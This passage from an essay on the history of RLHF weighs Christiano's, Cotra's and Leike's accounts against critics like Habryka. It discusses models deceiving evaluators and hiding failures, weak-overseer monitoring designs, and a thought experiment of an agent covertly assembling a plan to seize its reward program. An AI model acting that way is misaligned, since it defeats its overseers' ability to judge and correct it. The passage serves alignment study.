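| He worried about treacherous turns | The 2017 slides list robust learning as unsolved; in March 2018 he discussed searching for situations in which an agent would behave badly | Compatible for 2017, largely confirmed for 2018 |
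| Most researchers thought human feedback was impractical | The 2016 list of safety problems treated its cost as an open problem | Compatible |
| He built RLHF to encourage work on fixes | The 2017 paper mentions no fixes; the 2019 language-model paper names three schemes it was meant to lead to | Compatible for 2017, confirmed for 2019 |
| Amodei persuaded him to use real people | The 2017 experiments used both people and a simulated overseer | Memory |
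| He planned an amplification prototype for about the end of 2018 | The 2018 amplification experiments used puzzles and a hand-coded expert | Memory |

The 2016 essay supports the most important recollection in his 2023 account, that he foresaw the limits of human judgment. But the essay is more careful. It explains when we lose our reason to trust a high rating, which is weaker than predicting that the whole method might be unworkable.

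Christiano later dated his first post on the topic to 2015, which seems slightly off, because in December 2014 he had already described an agent that learns to predict a person's ratings and acts on its predictions. He may have meant his first post about training on feedback in the modern way. Either way, the 2015 date makes his interest look more recent than it was.

The delays he described also fit the publication dates. He wrote that both of his language-model timelines were about 2.5 times too optimistic. Counting from June 2017, he had allowed roughly a year for RLHF on language models and a year and a half for amplification. Multiplying by 2.5 gives the end of 2019 and early 2021. OpenAI's first paper on RLHF for language models appeared in 2019. Its work on summarising books, the closest thing to amplification with language models, appeared in 2021. This makes the plan believable,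 but it would take something like an email or a planning document from 2017 to show what he intended to do next, because published papers can't show that.

The documents only partly support his reason for doing RLHF first. Amplification did have to learn from a limited amount of expensive feedback, so a way to learn efficiently from people had to come first. But the 2018 experiments showed that amplification could do this without RLHF, so it is less clear whether that method had to be RLHF.

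### How long could the simple version last?

Christiano's account partly supports his defenders, who often use it to argue that he saw RLHF only as a component. He wrote that many possible fixes would have "the same basic structure" of learning from expensive evaluations. But he also thought it was very unclear whether the difficulties would become fatal before or after AI systems were powerful enough to completely transform human society, including alignment research.

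If the difficulties arise before AI systems can do much of the remaining alignment research, RLHF by itself fails when it is most needed, and alignment depends on finding the larger scheme in time. If they arise later, simple RLHF might be enough to produce those systems. It would still be a stopgap, but a very important one. Christiano didn't claim to know which would happen.

His plans for future work show the same uncertainty. He was still excited about what he called "straightforward" improvements, such as combining human and AI work to produce better feedback. He thought these would give researchers a good chance of aligning modestly superhuman AI without having to solve the most confusing problems for a long time. He considered debate and recursive reward modeling plausible for "mildly superhuman systems". This is more optimistic than saying that RLHF was only ever a building block,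 though it doesn't amount to calling basic RLHF a candidate solution for every future system.

There are other reasons to be cautious about this testimony. Christiano gave it just after ChatGPT had made his work famous, in reply to people who said the work had done harm. By then, it was more comfortable to say the work had been meant as a first step than as a solution. Six people wrote the 2017 paper, and Christiano's account isn't evidence of what the three at DeepMind thought.

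But some of his admissions hurt his own case. In the discussion under his post, he wrote that most of the follow-up work to RLHF hadn't worked well with models as large as GPT-3, so researchers could have waited and done something else in the meantime. He had expected debate and task decomposition to start giving interesting results with models about the size of Curie, one of the smaller versions of GPT-3, but the models had to be roughly a hundred times larger. People who are trying to make their past look better don't usually volunteer a mistake of that size, and this one makes sense only if he had been expecting to use those schemes.

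### What other people remember

Ajeya Cotra, who later managed funding for technical AI safety at Open Philanthropy, gave a similar explanation. In 2022 she had argued in a long post that training on human feedback alone would probably lead to AI takeover, unless developers took specific countermeasures. A reader asked why safety-minded people worked on it, then. The reply was her own, as Cotra, in *All of Ajeya Cotra's Comments + Replies*, makes clear. She gave three reasons:

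- Human feedback was better than automated rewards, such as winning games or predicting text, and she wrote that it seemed good to move the culture at AI laboratories towards it.
- Researchers needed human feedback to work fairly well before they could test debate, recursive reward modeling and other strategies that build on it.
- It gave them a realistic baseline, so they could tell whether a more elaborate scheme was actually an improvement.

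She probably wrote her comment before ChatGPT's release, because she described OpenAI's work on AI-written critiques, published in June 2022, as recent. So the claim that the method was a component of a solution to alignment wasn't invented to deal with the reaction to ChatGPT.

Cotra wasn't an author of the early papers, and she introduced her reasons with "According to my understanding". We can check her reason about debate and recursive reward modeling against the 2018 papers on those schemes, which use a learned model of human judgments. Her reason about laboratory culture is harder to find in what the researchers published at the time.

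Cotra also wrote that many of the people who had worked on human feedback, "certainly including Paul", agreed that it was likely to lead to takeover if used alone. That is stronger than Christiano's statement a few months later. He thought existing arguments made it plausible that a system would deceive its overseers despite simple countermeasures, but wrote that they "definitely can't get you to 90% rather than 50%". The two statements are consistent if Cotra meant what would eventually happen with no countermeasures. Still, an account by someone sympathetic to Christiano can make his earlier views sound more definite than they were.

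Leike's later statements fit the limits he described in 2018, but his goal changed. *lessons from jan leike*, a collection of quotations, includes a remark from March 2022, eight months before ChatGPT, that if we can't evaluate what an AI system is doing, we don't know whether it is behaving as we intend. He and his colleagues had already made the same argument for recursive reward modeling.

By 2023, Jan Leike was leading OpenAI's new Superalignment project. In AXRP's *24 - Superalignment with Jan Leike* (2023), he told interviewer Daniel Filan that a key task was to align an automated alignment researcher, a system that would take over as much of his team's work as possible. He didn't expect such a system to have the same mix of skills as a person, since language models were already vastly better than people at some things, such as translation.

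In another interview that year, Leike said that people alive today might not be able to solve the problem of aligning superintelligence, but that this wasn't the problem they fundamentally needed to solve. He said that aligning the next generation of systems, which he called GPT-N+1, was substantially easier. In the 2018 plan, each agent would help people evaluate the next one. In the later plan, each generation would also help invent the methods for aligning its successor. This leaves more room for the original method to be wrong, because people or AI systems could replace it along the way.

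In 2018, Leike and his colleagues hoped to remove an entire class of safety problems. His 2023 position was more modest, so interpreting the 2018 agenda through it would understate what they hoped to achieve.

Leike later moved to Anthropic, where he has kept working on tasks that people find hard to evaluate. In January 2026 he wrote an essay titled "Alignment is not solved". *lessons from jan leike* quotes his remark that researchers are still doing alignment on easy mode because "our models aren't really superhuman yet". He evidently didn't think years of successful training with human feedback had settled how to align superhuman models.

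Christiano's account also contains second-hand evidence about Amodei and Irving. He recalls that Amodei pushed for real human feedback, which is evidence of what Amodei thought would make a convincing experiment, but not of whether he thought the method would scale to superhuman systems. The texts Amodei signed are better evidence, including OpenAI's 2017 warning about tricked evaluators and the 2018 papers on amplification and debate. Christiano's description of Irving is easier to believe, because Irving was the first author of the debate paper in May 2018 and a co-author of the 2019 paper that described RLHF on language models as a step towards debate. But Christiano's memory is the only evidence that Irving already had this sequence in mind when he arrived.

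### Did RLHF mainly speed up commercial AI?

Two weeks after ChatGPT's release, Buck (2022) pointed out in *Trying to disambiguate different questions about whether RLHF is “good”* that people were asking several questions at once. For instance, whether researchers should work on schemes that use RLHF as a building block is a different question from whether RLHF is good in general. Most of the criticism Christiano answered in January was about the effects of the research, and someone could accept everything he remembered about his motives and still think he should have worked on something else.

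Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, made the best-developed case of this kind. He was sceptical before ChatGPT was released. In a 2022 exchange with Cotra, he wrote that OpenAI's empirical work on safety had "approximately just produced capability progress". He thought the summarisation work was probably bad for the world, though he wasn't very confident.

After ChatGPT's release, he argued that RLHF was roughly the only difference between ChatGPT and GPT-3. He said ChatGPT had started a race between Google and Microsoft, and estimated that this had the same effect as about $10 billion of extra investment in AI capabilities. He didn't think someone else would have produced the same result, because no other capabilities-focused laboratory had built its own RLHF system. He discounted Anthropic because many of its staff had come from OpenAI. He also said that a year and a half had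 passed between GPT-3 and ChatGPT without anyone doing it. The gap was actually nearly two and a half years, from June 2020 to November 2022, which strengthens his argument.

Christiano replied that RLHF had made only a modest difference. He thought it mattered more that OpenAI had trained ChatGPT to talk directly to users and had made it easy to try, at a time when most people hadn't noticed how good language models had become. He thought they would have noticed by the release of GPT-4 at the latest. He also expected training on examples of good conversations to have had a very similar effect. Cotra also credited the free and convenient chat interface. Matthew Barnett, another participant, disagreed with her. He had tested an earlier OpenAI model by having it write dialogues and wasn't impressed, but he found ChatGPT clearly better on its release day.

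Christiano's claim that imitation works nearly as well is hard to reconcile with a 2020 paper he co-wrote, in which a small RLHF model wrote better summaries than an imitation model ten times its size. He could answer that the imitation model had learned from mediocre summaries. OpenAI later trained imitation models partly on responses that labellers had given top marks, which were much better examples. But collecting those marks also requires human feedback, so comparing these models with RLHF models is better evidence about the value of reinforcement learning than about the value of human feedback.

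Another participant suggested that RLHF improves a model's good answers modestly and does more to prevent bad ones. This would matter to a company deciding whether it can release a product without embarrassing itself. In February 2023, Habryka pointed to Sydney, the erratic chatbot that Microsoft had added to Bing. If Microsoft had trained Sydney without RLHF, as the writer Gwern guessed, the next best method had produced something that Habryka considered commercially unviable. The evidence is weak, because another commenter thought that Microsoft had just trained it badly. Sydney repeated itself in ways that well-made models trained without RLHF didn't.

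Habryka and Christiano were closer on the size of the effect than they first seemed. Habryka defined AI investment very broadly and put it at $200–500 billion for 2023, so his $10 billion was an increase of about 2–5%. Christiano said he was probably happy to agree with that.

The remaining disagreement was over how much not releasing ChatGPT would have delayed artificial general intelligence. Christiano guessed one to four weeks, and Habryka guessed 8–16 weeks. Habryka thought the extra money would go more directly into building powerful AI than most AI investment does. He also worried that it would bring in more companies and make regulation harder. Neither could measure any of this. Christiano estimated that his own work on RLHF and early language-model training had sped up artificial general intelligence by a few days in total.

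Christiano also argued that RLHF would have happened anyway, and that doing it sooner gave researchers more time to work on whatever came next. Habryka's objection is strongest against this argument, because both the benefit and the harm come from doing RLHF sooner. The extra years are useful for safety only if researchers use them to make progress on the harder problems. Christiano acknowledged that debate and decomposition needed much larger models than he had expected, so for several years there was less to gain from having RLHF early.

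### Does RLHF hide problems?

Other critics argued that RLHF removes a model's visible faults but leaves the dangerous ones, because people can't penalise bad behaviour that looks good to them. Once the visible faults are gone, developers may feel safe, lose the motivation to look for a deeper fix, and find the problem harder to study.

Cotra thought training would push models in this direction, because in almost any complicated task a model could do slightly better by telling evaluators what they want to hear or covering up small failures.

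Christiano accepted that some bad behaviour looks fine, but replied that researchers can still train models without RLHF, or use a weak overseer and have a stronger one check the results. He also thought RLHF makes the problem easier to study, because it produces realistic examples of models misleading their overseers. In 2024, Wen and colleagues used a version of the weak-overseer design, limiting their judges to a few minutes per answer.

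He replied separately to the worry about motivation, arguing that if researchers had held back RLHF, companies would have tried "a thousand other hacks" and then used RLHF when they needed it, rather than look for a deeper solution. That seems right about companies with a product to fix, but it doesn't help a company that has already used its best judges to train a model, since nobody better is available to check it. Researchers can study hidden faults by making an overseer deliberately weak, but in a real product the same faults can remain hidden because nobody knows the overseer is weak.

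RLHF gave some people a false sense of security. A junior alignment researcher who later compiled a long list of its problems admitted to once thinking it was a not-too-bad solution to part of the alignment problem. But the researcher blamed this on how confusing the method is and didn't accuse its inventors of promising a solution.

### Is the whole approach impractical?

The most serious criticism was that learning from human evaluations can't lead to an alignment method for powerful AI, even if the evaluators have help. If so, RLHF wasn't a first step towards such a method, and working on it made the field less willing to admit that it needed a completely different approach. Christiano wrote that this would be "a pretty powerful argument against RLHF" if true, largely because most of the benefits he claimed wouldn't be real.

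A thought experiment from the discussion under his post shows why someone might believe it. Suppose an agent receives its reward from a program that it could in principle take over. The program penalises the agent for getting close to doing this, so the agent learns to stay away. But the agent also gets a reward for exploring, and it gradually learns many facts about its environment that look harmless one at a time, so the program doesn't penalise it for learning them. Eventually it combines these facts into a plan, takes over the program in a single episode and gives itself a very high reward.

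Being able to judge finished work isn't enough for an overseer to notice the plan. Amplification or debate might help, but only if they reveal what the agent has worked out before it acts.

Christiano agreed that systems trained for high reward would sometimes behave like this. He expected to see it first in weak systems with weak overseers, where researchers could study it and learn how to prevent it in stronger ones. He thought the critics were too confident about three things:

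- **When the difficulties start.** Almost all the arguments apply only to systems beyond human level, and it isn't clear how far beyond.
- **How likely deception is.** He called this a completely open empirical question, at least if developers take simple countermeasures.
- **Whether RLHF can improve.** He saw no good argument that fundamental improvements were infeasible.

He also complained that Yudkowsky dismissed plans as too complicated to work in practice, even though some were hardly more complex than RLHF with AI assistants helping the raters. The book-summarising project is evidence for his view, because OpenAI built a system of that kind and it ran. It doesn't show that such a system would catch an agent hiding a plan, since nobody had reason to think the summariser was hiding anything.

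This dispute, like his own plans for RLHF, depends on whether weak systems show the dangerous behaviour early enough, and in a similar enough form, for researchers to learn from it. If a system first attempts serious deception when it can already succeed, studying weaker systems won't have prepared anyone for it.

### What the authors claimed and what companies did

All three criticisms could hold even if the authors never called RLHF a solution. Habryka's argument is about investment, and the worry about hidden problems is about what developers and the public came to believe. The critics who allege impracticality assume that the authors had a larger plan, and argue that the plan won't work. Quoting the early papers therefore doesn't answer most of these critics, because they weren't claiming that the papers called RLHF a solution.

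What the researchers wrote at the time is the main evidence of whether they claimed to have a solution, and Christiano's later account adds only a little. To judge whether companies treated RLHF as a solution, we need to look at what they released, what they relied on to make it safe, and how much they spent on anything else.

The companies' public statements mostly suggest that they didn't believe RLHF was enough. According to *My thoughts on OpenAI’s alignment plan*, an outsider's assessment, OpenAI planned to use RLHF and recursive reward modeling to build AI systems that were better than people at alignment research, not to produce a full solution that would work on a superintelligent system. When OpenAI announced the Superalignment project in July 2023, it wrote that it had no solution for steering or controlling a potentially superintelligent AI. An essayist who criticised the companies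 over ChatGPT's failures reported that people working there freely admitted in conversation that they had no better technique ready for much smarter future systems.

But companies can admit that a method won't work forever and still depend on it today. OpenAI released InstructGPT and ChatGPT while methods for overseeing harder tasks were still being researched. Using a stopgap this way may be reasonable while people can still judge most of a model's work, but it becomes reckless if the company keeps releasing more capable models without ever having a better method.

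OpenAI also promised the Superalignment project 20% of its computing resources, which suggests that it took the gap seriously. The amount of computing the project received would be much better evidence of the company's priorities than the promise.
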